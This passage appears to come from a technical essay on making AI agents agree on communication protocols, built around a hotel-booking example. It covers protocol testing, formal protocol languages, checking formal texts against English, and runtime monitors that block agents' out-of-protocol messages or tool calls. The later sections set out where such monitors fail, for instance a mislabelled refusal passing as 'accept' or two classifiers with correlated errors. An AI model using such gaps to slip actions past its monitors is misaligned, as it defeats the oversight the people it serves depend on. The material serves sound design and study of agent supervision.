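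Consider a simplified hotel program with four states, in which it waits for a request, an answer to its quote, or a payment, or has finished. It can receive four messages ("request", "accept", "refuse" and "pay") and answers any message out of turn with an error. Four sequences are enough to reach all the states, including the empty sequence for the starting state. Three messages are enough to tell the states apart, because only one state answers "request" with a quote, only one takes "accept", and only one answers "pay" with a booking reference. The number of tests is then at most

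$$4 \cdot 3 \cdot \sum_{i=0}^{k+1} 4^i = 4^{k+3} - 4.$$

If the program has no extra states, 60 tests are enough, and a computer could run them in moments. But as Vaandrager and Melse point out, each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double its number of states. A model might easily add a few, such as one that records whether the customer has visited before.

| Extra yes-or-no variables | Possible states | $k$ | Tests |
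|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 16,380 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | about 1.1 billion |
| 3 | 32 | 28 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method covers many more programs than its inventors claimed. The number of extra states doesn't matter as long as the program can reach each of them within $k$ inputs of a state that $C$ reaches. With $k = 1$, the hotel program needs 252 tests, even if it has a dozen extra states instead of one. For a small program, this assumption is more realistic than a limit on the number of extra states, but it excludes a program that behaves normally for nine requests and differently on the tenth.

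The traveler's agent has no access to the hotel's code, so it can't check either assumption for that code. The W-method also requires an exact state machine to test against, rather than a prose document. The traveler's model could write its own version of the hotel's program and use that as the specification. The hotel would then have to provide a copy of its program for testing, and if the two versions disagreed, the traveler's agent couldn't determine which was wrong.

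### Two readings of one message

*PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of software that reads a Python storage format, describes this kind of comparison as differential testing, in which a tester gives two or more programs the same input and looks for different results. The technique doesn't require a formal specification, but it can't detect a mistake that all the programs share. *VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser, the part of a program that turns incoming bytes into data, for a compact message encoding used in 4G and 5G. Comparing it with existing parsers revealed 20 types of departure from the standard. Four of these occurred in every existing parser tested, so comparing those parsers only with each other would have missed them. Two programs written by the same model may also share mistakes. For example, if both multiply a total price by the number of nights, they will exchange every message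 correctly but overcharge the traveler.

Security researchers call it a parser differential when two parsers read the same message differently. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes one in the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. An attacker requests a certificate for a name made up of PayPal's address, an invisible null character, and the attacker's own domain. The certificate authority reads the whole name, sees that it ends in the attacker's domain, and signs the certificate. Some browsers treat the null character as the end of the name, so they accept the certificate as PayPal's.

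Messages between AI agents have the same weakness. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which agents attach evidence to their claims, for example that a program passed its tests or that a person approved a refund. Every receiver should reach the same verdict on the same message, but common programs interpret even some simple values differently. Some read the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1 because they treat a number with a leading zero as octal, while macOS reads it as 127.0.0.1. One JSON parser turns the number 1e400 into infinity, and another reports an error. A protocol document that specifies only "JSON" therefore does not settle how to handle such cases.

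Ghosh solves this by accepting only values in a simple form that all the relevant programs are known to read the same way. A network address, for instance, must be four decimal numbers without leading zeros. In the first full test, two separately written verifiers disagreed on 5 of 879 messages, all because of numbers like 1e400. After Ghosh added a rule for such numbers, the verifiers agreed on all 926 messages in a larger set. The specification now comes with 187 test cases, compared with four to eight in DelftClaw's documents.

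Sassaman and colleagues argue that designers should prevent such problems by keeping message formats simple. They treat the valid messages of a protocol as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar. An algorithm can determine whether two grammars allow exactly the same messages if both define regular languages, which a program can recognize with a fixed amount of memory. The same is true of deterministic context-free languages, which allow nested structures but give the parser only one possible move at each step. No algorithm can do this in general for more powerful grammars, starting with nondeterministic context-free ones. Sassaman and colleagues therefore recommend that designers use the simplest format that does the job, and that programmers generate parsers from its grammar instead of writing them by hand.

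By their classification, even a length field makes a format too complex, since the value of one part determines the size of another. In practice, this is often harmless. Echo's messages begin with a two-byte length, which limits the text to 65,535 bytes, so the set of possible messages is finite, and any finite set is a regular language. Undecidability also doesn't rule out a proof about a particular parser, as *VUPER* demonstrates for a complicated standard. Two parsers can also accept exactly the same messages but interpret them differently. For example, both might accept the date 04/05/2027, but one could read it as April 5 and the other as May 4.

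The advice suits agents well, because they have no old software to support when they invent a new protocol. They can choose from a few simple formats that people have already written and tested parsers for, so their models don't have to write new ones.

They would also have to reject messages that don't fit the format. Internet engineers long followed Postel's law, the principle that a program should be strict about what it sends but tolerant of what it receives. Sassaman and colleagues object that tolerance leads programs to treat the same faulty message differently. An agent that passes every unreadable message to its language model is about as tolerant as a program can be. It may accept some bookings that a strict program would refuse, but the other side can't predict how the model will interpret the message.

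Even strict parsing doesn't solve the problem of the 24-hour quote, because the hotel's program and the traveler's can parse the acceptance identically and still reach different results about whether it was late.

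## Negotiating in a formal language

The hotel's program and the traveler's program disagreed about the late acceptance because two models had interpreted the same English sentence separately. Agents can avoid this by writing their agreement in a formal language. They still negotiate the agreement at runtime, but ordinary software then checks the text and uses it to determine what each side may do.

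Existing designs give agents different amounts of freedom. Agents can choose a finished protocol from a library, modify one they are given, or write a new one.

### Choosing from a library

A session type fixes the order of messages, whereas a protocol in BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language that Singh introduced in 2011, specifies what an agent has to know before it can send each message. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes the language and its software. Every message carries named pieces of information, called parameters. The sender must already know the value of each "in" parameter. It must not yet know the value of an "out" parameter, because it creates that value by sending the message, and nobody can change the value afterward. A third label, "nil", marks a value that the sender must not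 know and doesn't create.

The hotel booking could look like this in BSPL:

| Message | Sender | Must already know (in) | Creates (out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | traveler | nothing | ID, dates |
| quote | hotel | ID, dates | price |
| accept | traveler | ID, price | decision, guest name |
| refuse | traveler | ID, price | decision, outcome |
| pay | traveler | ID, price, guest name | payment |
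| reference | hotel | ID, payment | outcome |

The table implies an order for the messages without stating one. The traveler can't pay before accepting, because payment needs the guest name, which only "accept" creates. The traveler also can't both accept and refuse, because each of these messages creates "decision", and after sending one, the traveler already knows its value and can't create it again. Each booking has its own ID, so an agent can handle several bookings at once without mixing them up.

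BSPL doesn't fix the order of messages that don't depend on each other. In an example by Chopra and colleagues, a buyer who has requested an item can pay at any time, and the seller can ship it at any time after receiving the request. BSPL also allows the earlier exchange of passport details and hotel terms, since neither message needs information from the other. Messages can arrive in any order, and duplicates are harmless because they contain nothing new for the receiver. Agents can therefore use BSPL over networks that lose or reorder messages, whereas the session types described earlier don't allow for such networks.

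A program called Tango checks whether a BSPL protocol is safe and live before anyone uses it. A protocol is safe if no run can give a parameter two values, and live if every run can still be completed. Chopra and colleagues' purchase protocol has 12 complete sequences of sending and receiving messages. Tango finds that all 12 are equivalent, and checks each property in about a millisecond.

This check would catch the problem of the expiring quote. Suppose a designer adds an "expired" message, which the hotel can send after its quote and which also creates "decision". An agent can check only what it knows, so the traveler may accept while "expired" is still on its way, and "decision" then has two values. Tango reports such protocols as unsafe and prints the run in which the conflict occurs.

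A live protocol can always continue, but nothing forces an agent to send the next message. A seller who has shipped an item and received no money can't tell whether the payment got lost or the buyer never sent it. Chopra and colleagues address this by letting the seller's agent send reminders, for example once a day and at most five times.

*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026) puts a language model in charge of such an agent. The user picks protocols and roles from a list and states a goal in ordinary language, such as an item to buy, a budget and a delivery address. An adapter then records all messages and works out which ones the agent may send next. It gives these to the model as partly completed forms. The model picks a form and fills in the new values, and the adapter checks the result and sends it. The model decides whether a price is acceptable, but it can't pay for a room it hasn't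 accepted, because the adapter doesn't give it a form for that.

Joshi and colleagues describe seven runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. As a buyer, the agent requested a pen, received quotes of $5 and $4, and accepted the lower one, which took 20 seconds and four model calls. It also played a merchant in a shipping protocol, and then both roles at once without confusing the orders. When a protocol offered a choice of delivery, the agent chose express for a user who wanted the pen "ASAP" and standard for one who wanted the cheapest option. In the last run, the agent was still buying a pen when an order for a trolley arrived, and it completed both purchases. The adapter never had to reject a message.

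Seven runs show that the design works, but not how reliable it is. Even if the runs were a random sample, the failure rate could still be as high as 35 percent, by the formula used for worked examples in the previous section. Joshi and colleagues also had no other system for comparison. But the guarantee about message order comes from the adapter, which would block an illegal message no matter how often the model generated one. The guarantee covers only agents that have an adapter, so the traveler's adapter can't stop the hotel's agent from sending a message out of turn.

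Ahoy's users still have to choose the roles. Ciortea, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Enactment of Declarative Interaction Protocols in Dynamically Open Settings*, built a marketplace where agents choose roles themselves. An agent entering the marketplace finds links to the available protocols, the goods on offer and the other agents, which list the roles they can play. It then offers another agent a role through a small negotiation protocol, which every agent has to know beforehand. Agents in the prototype bought and sold rugs this way, but they ran code written for that marketplace. Ciortea and colleagues leave open how an agent could judge whether it suits a role in a protocol it has just discovered.

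They also assume that the marketplace's designers have made sure every protocol is safe and live, but these properties don't prevent every problem. In the rug protocol, which is both safe and live, the buyer pays before the seller hands over the rug, so a seller can keep the money without handing it over.

### Varying a given protocol

An agent has more freedom if it can change its own side of a protocol without asking the others to change theirs. Subtyping determines which changes are safe. When messages wait in queues, no algorithm can decide this in every case, so good variants of subtyping are hard to find.

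*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, a system in which a language model proposes variants of a program and a checker rejects any it can't confirm as safe. In the paper's example, a program collects updates from two clients, first P and then Q, and sends a standard or a weighted result to a third party. The program can safely read Q's updates first, because the updates don't depend on each other, and it can safely send the standard result every time. But if it stops reading Q's updates while the other participants carry on as before, they can deadlock.

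Syntropy checks a variant both while the language model is writing it and afterwards. After each token (a small piece of text), Syntropy parses the unfinished protocol, treats the missing parts as holes, and tests whether some way of filling them could still give a safe variant. If it finds that none could, it drops that attempt and continues with others. Once a variant is complete, a second check compares all of it with the original. This check always finishes and never approves an unsafe variant, but it rejects some safe ones.

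Li and colleagues trained five open models on examples of safe variants and tested them on 100 other protocols. Without the checks, 85.0 percent of their main model's outputs were grammatical, and 60.4 percent of those were safe variants. With the checks, 96.7 percent were grammatical, and 99.2 percent of those were safe variants. For all five models, between 95.6 and 99.5 percent of the grammatical outputs were safe variants when the checks were used.

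The improvement matters less for safety than for cost, because an agent can run the final check on any candidate and throw away the failures. Without checks during writing, about

$$0.850 \times 0.604 \approx 0.51$$

of the outputs were usable, compared with 0.96 with them. But checking roughly tripled the number of tokens. If both methods produced about the same number of candidates, it would have been cheaper to let the model write freely and discard half of what it wrote.

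Li and colleagues also gave the same prompts to two much larger models without training them. GPT-5.5 produced variants for only 18 of the 100 protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4, although over 95 percent of their grammatical variants were safe. Stronger models have appeared since, and a prompt written for them might work better.

The main limitation for the hotel is that a variant can't contain anything the other side isn't ready for, such as a request for a deposit. Syntropy's protocols also contain message names but no data, so the checker wouldn't detect it if the hotel changed its quotes from a price per night to a price for the whole stay. The permitted reorderings also include the one described earlier, in which the traveler's program accepts the quote before reading it.

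### Writing a new protocol

If the hotel wants a deposit, the agents need a new protocol. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no study that guarantees, before execution, the soundness of a plan that an agent assembles at runtime. ZipperGen, the system by Bollig and colleagues, provides this guarantee for one aspect of a plan, the coordination among its participants.

ZipperGen builds on message sequence charts, a standard notation from telecommunications. A chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message, with time running downward. One chart shows one run. To describe all the runs of an exchange, ZipperGen uses a short program called a global workflow, which can contain messages, local actions, choices and loops. A local action can be a model call, a tool call or a decision by a person. Each choice or loop names the one participant who decides. A booking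 with a payment service could look like this:

```
msg Traveler(dates) -> Hotel(dates)
act Hotel: price = make_quote(dates)
msg Hotel(price) -> Traveler(price)
act Traveler: ok = decide(price)
if ok@Traveler then {
  msg Traveler(card) -> Payment(card)
  act Payment: receipt = charge(card)
  msg Payment(receipt) -> Hotel(receipt)
  act Hotel: reference = book(dates)
  msg Hotel(reference) -> Traveler(reference)
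} else { epsilon }
```

The expression `ok@Traveler` means that the traveler decides, and `epsilon` means that nothing happens. With session types, projection failed for a booking like this one because nobody told the payment service about a refusal. ZipperGen accepts such a booking and adds the missing messages. It finds every participant that acts in either branch, here the hotel and the payment service, and makes the traveler's program send each of them "true" or "false" as soon as it has decided.

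In general, let $B$ decide between the workflows $P_\top$ and $P_\bot$, and let $\mathcal L(P)$ be the set of participants in $P$. The control messages go to

$$R = \big(\mathcal L(P_\top) \cup \mathcal L(P_\bot)\big) \setminus \{B\},$$

and the projection $\pi_A$ for a participant $A$ is

$$\pi_A = \begin{cases} \text{decide; send the result to everyone in } R\text{; continue as } \pi_A(P_\top) \text{ or } \pi_A(P_\bot) & \text{if } A = B\\ \text{receive the result from } B\text{; continue as } \pi_A(P_\top) \text{ or } \pi_A(P_\bot) & \text{if } A \in R\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

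Projection is therefore always defined. Unlike with session types, no branches need merging, because a participant that acts in either branch learns which one was chosen, and any other participant does nothing in both. A model that writes a workflow only has to get the grammar and the data types right. Each decision among $n$ participants requires up to $n-1$ extra messages, or two for the booking above.

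Control messages also keep independent messages in order. In an example by Bollig and colleagues, a planner sends a plan to a reviewer and then to an executor, and both report to an orchestrator. If the executor finished first, an orchestrator that took the first message to arrive could read the executor's result when its program needed the review, and the run could no longer finish correctly. The control message signals that a review is coming, so the orchestrator waits for it.

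The main theorem compares the workflow with the projected programs. Let $[\![P]\!]$ be the set of charts that a workflow $P$ describes, $\mathcal D_P$ the projected programs together, and $\text{erase}$ an operation that deletes the control messages from a chart. Then

$$\text{for every } M \in [\![P]\!] \text{ there is an } \hat M \in [\![\mathcal D_P]\!] \text{ with } \text{erase}(\hat M) = M,$$

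$$\text{for every } \hat M \in [\![\mathcal D_P]\!], \quad \text{erase}(\hat M) \in [\![P]\!].$$

Apart from the control messages, the programs' complete runs are thus exactly those that the workflow describes. Bollig and colleagues also prove, as a corollary, that every partial run can be extended to a complete one, so the programs cannot deadlock. They checked all their results with the proof assistant Lean, which is an advantage because others have found errors in published proofs about session types.

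The theorem covers only finite runs and assumes that every loop ends, so it doesn't apply to a traveler who asks for new quotes forever. It also assumes that each action returns a value of the right type and that every message arrives, in the order sent. If a model call never returns, the exchange stops, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The theorem doesn't cover content, so `decide` can accept a terrible price. ZipperGen is a Python program that follows the formal definitions and runs every participant as a thread on one system. Two strangers would each have to run their own part, and neither could be sure that the other was doing so.

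Another approach is to let the model write freely and then search the result for errors. In a system from Rutgers University's Sensing & Reasoning Lab, a model writes a coordination protocol in PlusCal, a language for describing algorithms. A model checker explores the protocol's possible runs, and the model uses any failed run it finds to repair the protocol. The model isn't limited to constructions that are safe by design, but the process may take several rounds. The lab then turns the verified protocol into prompts for the agents. Since an agent may not follow its prompt, the system also needs a monitor.

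### Accepted but wrong

Bollig and colleagues tested whether models can write workflows for ZipperGen. They asked each model for a workflow that divides the following calculation among three calculators:

$$(2-4)(2+3) + \frac{3}{3-x}, \qquad x \in \{2, 3\}$$

For $x = 2$ the result is $-7$. For $x = 3$ the fraction would require division by zero, in which case the whole result was supposed to be 0. Each model had five runs for each value of $x$ and up to eight attempts per run. After a rejected attempt, it received the error message and tried again.

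| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these models are old by late 2026, and current ones would probably write acceptable workflows more often. With ten runs each, the ranking also means little. The wrong answers all came from the same misreading. The models set only the fraction to 0 instead of the whole result, so their workflows returned $-10$ rather than 0 for $x = 3$. These workflows still had the right grammar and types, the theorem applied to them in full, and the calculators exchanged every message correctly.

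A protocol can therefore be provably free of deadlock and still not do what anyone intended. If the model had put the `charge` action before the traveler's decision in the booking workflow, ZipperGen would have accepted that workflow too, and the traveler would have paid for a room they refused.

When each agent writes its own code from an English document, a misreading can show up as a mismatch between the programs. With a formal protocol, one model resolves the ambiguity and both sides run the result, so a mistake no longer causes a mismatch and neither side gets an error.

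### Comparing the formal text with the words

No software can prove that a formal text matches an agreement in English, because the English has no exact meaning to compare the text with. Software can still look for signs of a mismatch.

One way to check a formal text is to translate it back into plain English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model does this without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. The paper shows why such a check is needed with a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In another case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal contract specified removing the last. The contract passed verification, but the first model's description of the result, "all elements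 except the last one", revealed the mistake. When the first model was shown the request, the method caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty texts, probably because the model described what it expected to find.

For contracts in the language Dafny, the method caught 94.5 percent of the faulty ones and approved 91.7 percent of the correct ones. Suppose a quarter of all translations are faulty, which is close to what Amster and colleagues cite for one benchmark. The share of faulty texts among those that pass would then be

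$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.055}{0.25 \times 0.055 + 0.75 \times 0.917} \approx 0.02.$$

That would be a large improvement, from one in four to one in fifty, but it may be too optimistic for a protocol. The test set consisted of single contracts and theorems short enough to take in at once, and most of the faults were deliberate edits. Amster and colleagues also exclude texts whose meaning lies in their structure. The booking workflow is such a text, because the position of `charge` determines whether the traveler pays for a refused room.

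Software can do part of the comparison if the agents also formalize the back-translated English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that turns English into a formal text, translates it back, and formalizes the new English. A solver then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, some step changed the meaning. But equivalence proves little if the model makes the same mistake twice, and *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that such round trips aren't always a reliable indicator of a correct translation.

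Comparing translations that are less likely to share a mistake may work better. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes formalizing the same request in two languages with different structures and testing whether the results agree. Two negotiating agents could similarly translate the English agreement separately and compare the results. If the hotel's version starts the 24 hours when the quote is sent, and the traveler's starts them when the quote arrives, software can find the difference before any booking depends on it. The kind of disagreement between models that made DelftClaw's programs incompatible would then serve as a warning.

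Simulating a translated workflow on specific cases can also expose errors. The compiler in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) has a model do this, in addition to checking the workflow piece by piece. Some cases miss errors. In the arithmetic test, a workflow that sets only the fraction to 0 still gives the right answer for $x = 2$. When checking the order of messages, however, agents can sometimes examine every case. A workflow without loops that has $k$ yes-or-no decisions has at most $2^k$ combinations of branches, and the hotel booking has two. An agent can list both and compare each with its owner's instructions. A charge before the decision would show up in the branch where the traveler refuses.

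People can also read such cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) recommends showing examples to subject experts to help them detect errors and clarify ambiguous requirements. The formal text is much harder to read. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a player safe in a simulated game of capture the flag and let it complete its task. Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worse on the faulty ones, and those who knew formal methods were especially overconfident.

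Expert review and proof also catch different errors. *AuXSpec*, a test set of 300 programming problems with formal specifications, had errors in 22 of them. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), reviewers found nine faulty specifications whose theorems had already been proved but stated the wrong thing. Two others passed the review and were found only when someone tried to prove them.

None of these methods can settle a question that the owners left open. If the traveler's instructions are to hold the room "until Friday", the agent can read in the formal text that the hold ends at midnight on Thursday, Paris time, but the instructions aren't exact enough to confirm that the traveler meant this, so the agent would have to ask.

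## Checking messages as they pass

Even when the traveler's agent and the hotel's agent have a formal protocol, neither can tell whether the other's program follows it. But both can see the messages, and so can software placed between them. A monitor is a program that watches messages as they pass and reports or blocks those that break the protocol. It doesn't need anyone's code, so a traveler can use a monitor with any hotel, even one that lets a language model write every message.

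### From protocol to monitor

Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice*, give a procedure that turns a two-party session type into a monitor. The monitor sits on the channel between the two programs. Where the type tells a party to send a message, the monitor takes the message from that party and checks it before passing it on:

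$$[\![\oplus\{!\,l_i(B_i).S_i\}]\!] = \text{take } l_i(x);\; \begin{cases}\text{forward it and continue as } [\![S_i]\!] & \text{if } x \text{ has type } B_i\\ \text{stop and blame the sender} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $l_i$ is one of the permitted labels and $B_i$ is the data type that goes with it. A label that the type doesn't list also stops the exchange. The rule for receiving is the same, except that the message comes from the other party. For the hotel booking, the procedure produces a machine with six states.

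| State | What the monitor accepts | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "request" with dates, from the traveler | 2 |
| 2 | "quote" with a price, from the hotel | 3 |
| 3 | "accept" or "refuse", from the traveler | 4 after "accept", 6 after "refuse" |
| 4 | "pay" with an amount, from the traveler | 5 |
| 5 | "reference" with a string, from the hotel | 6 |
| 6 | nothing | none |

Suppose the traveler requests three nights. The monitor forwards the request and moves to state 2. It forwards the hotel's quote of $540 and then the traveler's acceptance, which brings it to state 4. The hotel then raises its prices, and its agent sends a second quote of $620. State 4 accepts only a payment from the traveler, so the monitor blocks the new quote, reports the hotel and stops. The traveler loses the booking but no money. If the hotel had sent the second quote one step later, in place of the booking reference,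 the monitor would have blocked that too, but the traveler would already have paid.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues also let designers attach conditions to values. If a designer required the amount in "pay" to equal the price in "quote", the monitor would block a payment of $620 after a quote of $540.

A monitor can instead run beside the hotel's program and receive a copy of each message. This adds no delay, and the exchange continues if the monitor crashes. But a forbidden message reaches its receiver before the monitor can report it.

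### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor knows what has happened so far in one run. It doesn't know what will happen next, or what the programs would have done in other circumstances. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what follows from this for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation. Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\Gamma$ the set of acceptable runs. $\Gamma$ is a safety property if

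$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

A property is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong at some particular step and no continuation $\tau$ can repair it. "No payment precedes an accepted quote" is a safety property because nothing that happens later can change the fact that a payment was made too early.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a booking reference" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Even if the hotel has been silent for an hour after the payment, it could still send the reference in the next minute, so the monitor can never declare the run a failure. The monitor also can't make the hotel answer.

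The rule that nobody should wait forever for a resource is not a safety property, but Schneider notes that it becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. Similarly, "the reference arrives within ten minutes of the payment" is a safety property. The monitor can report a breach after ten minutes, but it can't prevent one, because there is no message to block and it can't stop time from passing.

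The monitor's clock is still useful. In the earlier dispute over a quote valid for 24 hours, the hotel's program and the traveler's program measured from different moments. If the protocol defines the period by when messages pass the monitor, both sides get the same answer.

Monitors that can delay messages or send their own can enforce some properties that monitors that can only halt the exchange cannot. For example, a monitor could hold the traveler's payment until the hotel has sent a reference, then deliver both. The hotel would then never receive payment without sending a reference, but the reference could still be worthless, and both sides would have to trust whoever runs the monitor.

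### Violations that a monitor cannot detect

A monitor is sound if it blames only programs that would fail the type check. It is complete if it blames every such program in at least one run. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that their monitors are sound, and that no monitor working from messages alone can be both sound and complete for any protocol with at least one message.

To prove this, suppose the protocol requires the hotel to send a quote. One hotel program never sends anything, and another sends a correct quote after a long calculation. A complete monitor has to blame the silent program in some run. It does so having received nothing from that program, so it would also blame the slow program while that program was still calculating. The slow program is correct, so the monitor isn't sound.

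The same difficulty arises with receiving. A hotel program with no code for "refuse" fails the type check, but it behaves exactly like a correct program whenever the traveler accepts. When the traveler refuses, the program doesn't take the message, which from outside looks the same as being slow to read it.

A weaker result still holds. If a program fails the type check and contains no unreachable code, at least one run gets stuck through no fault of the other party. The monitor may be unable to assign blame in that run, and the run may not occur until the thousandth booking.

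Bartolo Burlò and colleagues reject timeouts because a monitor that timed out could report a slow but correct program as faulty. Their session types don't mention time, so in their theory a program can take any amount of time. The objection doesn't apply if the protocol contains a deadline, since a late program has then broken the protocol. Agents that negotiate an interface should therefore include a deadline for every message that a participant will wait for.

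### Several parties, and who is to blame

When a payment service joins the booking, a single monitor between the traveler and the hotel no longer checks every message. *Monitoring networks through multiparty session types*, by Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, gives a theory for networks like this, in which components send messages without waiting for each other. Each party gets its own monitor, generated from its projection of the global type. The payment service's monitor needs only a specification of the messages that service may send and receive, so no central program has to follow the whole exchange.

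The theory establishes that if every party is behind a monitor, the messages across the whole network follow the global type. This holds for any programs, whereas the session-type theorems described earlier required every program to pass a check before it ran. A monitor also doesn't change the behavior of a party that already follows its type.

This is a large gain for strangers, but somebody has to make sure the monitors are in place. If only the traveler has one, it can check what the traveler sends and receives, but not whether the payment service told the hotel about the money. An agent can also follow the global type without reaching the end of it. For example, a payment service can charge the card and then go silent without sending a forbidden message.

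Many systems will contain both code that has passed a type check and code that hasn't. Gradual session types, which Igarashi and colleagues introduced in 2017, allow both in one program. The language adds a runtime check wherever values or channels cross between the two. If a check fails, the error message identifies the side at fault, which the theory guarantees is the less precisely typed one.

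Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove a similar result for monitors. If a program has passed the type check and its monitored exchange gets stuck, the other side has sent a wrong message. An exchange that is waiting for a message that may still come doesn't count as stuck. A traveler whose program has passed the check can therefore be sure that a correct monitor will never blame that program.

The boundary can lie inside an AI agent, between the type-checked code that handles the messages and the language model that makes the choices.

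### Who decides what a message is

All of these monitors compare labels, so if the traveler writes "That works, provided we can check in early," something must first decide whether the sentence counts as an "accept".

A small open-source tool shows where this decision enters. PyPI's *llmcontract*, a package in the public index of Python software, applies the theory of Bartolo Burlò and colleagues to agents. A developer could write the traveler's side of the booking as

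```
!request.?quote.!{accept.!pay.?reference.end, refuse.end}
```

The monitor returns "Ok" for each permitted step. For a forbidden step, it returns "Violation" and the expected steps, then returns "Blocked" for every later step. It checks only the direction and label of each message, so a quote with a word instead of a number for its price would pass.

The developer also supplies a function that labels each of the model's responses. In the package's examples, this function tests whether the response contains a tool call, which has a definite answer. But another example, a protocol for booking flights, includes the step "UserApproval". If the user types an approval in their own words, a program can't recognize it with such a simple test and needs a classifier, probably another language model.

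Suppose the classifier is right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent. In an exchange of 20 messages, the chance that every label is right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

so nearly one run in five contains a wrong label. To get all 20 labels right in 99 percent of runs, the classifier would need an accuracy of $0.99^{1/20} \approx 0.9995$, or about one error in 2,000 messages.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a traveler who writes unclearly once will probably do it again. But dropping it doesn't change the picture much. By a classical inequality that Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply to groups of agents, the chance that all 20 labels are right lies between

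$$1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.80 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99,$$

however the errors are related. The figure of 82 percent is thus close to the worst case.

The assumption matters much more if a second classifier checks the first. With independent errors, both would be wrong on one message in 10,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how far this holds by giving 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents working in sequence. Some of the pairs were two copies of one model, Mistral Small. In 90 percent of the tasks where at least one copy failed, both did. If two classifiers with a 1 percent error rate overlapped as much, the share $x$ of messages that both got wrong would satisfy

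$$\frac{x}{0.02 - x} = 0.9, \qquad x \approx 0.0095,$$

which is almost the error rate of one classifier alone. This is only an illustration, since the agents in the experiment failed much more often than 1 percent of the time. The researchers found significantly less overlap when the second agent used a different model. Given two different models, it made no significant difference whether they came from different companies.

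The effect of a wrong label depends on the monitor's state. If the classifier labels a request "pay" in state 1, the monitor blocks a legitimate message, which is a nuisance but gets noticed. If the classifier labels a refusal "accept" in state 3, the monitor lets the message through, because both labels are allowed there, and the exchange continues as if the traveler had agreed.

The classifier needs at least one extra option for messages that don't fit any label the current state allows. A developer could reduce errors by limiting the classifier to the allowed labels, but then it would have to give every forbidden message an allowed label, and the monitor would never report a violation.

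Stated exactly, let $m_1, \dots, m_n$ be the messages that the monitor forwards, $\lambda$ the function that labels them, and $L$ the set of label sequences that the protocol permits, including unfinished ones. In every run, the monitor guarantees

$$\lambda(m_1)\,\lambda(m_2)\cdots\lambda(m_n) \in L.$$

The traveler wants the same to hold for the labels the senders meant, but this follows only in runs where $\lambda$ made no mistake.

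A central classifier solves one problem with free language. If the monitor attaches its label to each message and both programs act on that label, they always enter the same branch. For example, the hotel's program can't be waiting for a payment while the traveler's program waits for an answer about check-in. But if the label is wrong, both programs enter the wrong branch and neither gets an error.

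### Rules about what agents do

The labeling problem mostly disappears when a monitor checks tool calls instead of sentences. For example, a call to a payment tool has a name and an amount, which ordinary code can read. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo built such a monitor, ContrAgent, which inspects each call before the tool runs (*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026).

Their contracts are formulas in a temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. For example, the rule that an agent may pay only after accepting a quote is

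$$(\neg\,\text{pay}\;\mathsf U\;\text{accept}) \;\vee\; \mathsf G\,\neg\,\text{pay}.$$

The left side requires the agent not to pay until it has accepted. The right side covers runs in which it never pays. Software converts each formula into a state machine like the one for the hotel booking. A contract can also include an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as that a policy service supplies valid data. This lets the monitor distinguish the agent's faults from faults elsewhere.

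When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from its record and sends the model the steps that must come first, so the agent can try again. For a rule such as "send a confirmation after every refund", it keeps an obligation open until the agent meets it. If the agent is about to finish with an obligation open, ContrAgent sends a reminder, and it records a failure if the obligation is still open when the session ends.

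Xiao and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks in seven fields, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Each field had written rules that permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
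| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

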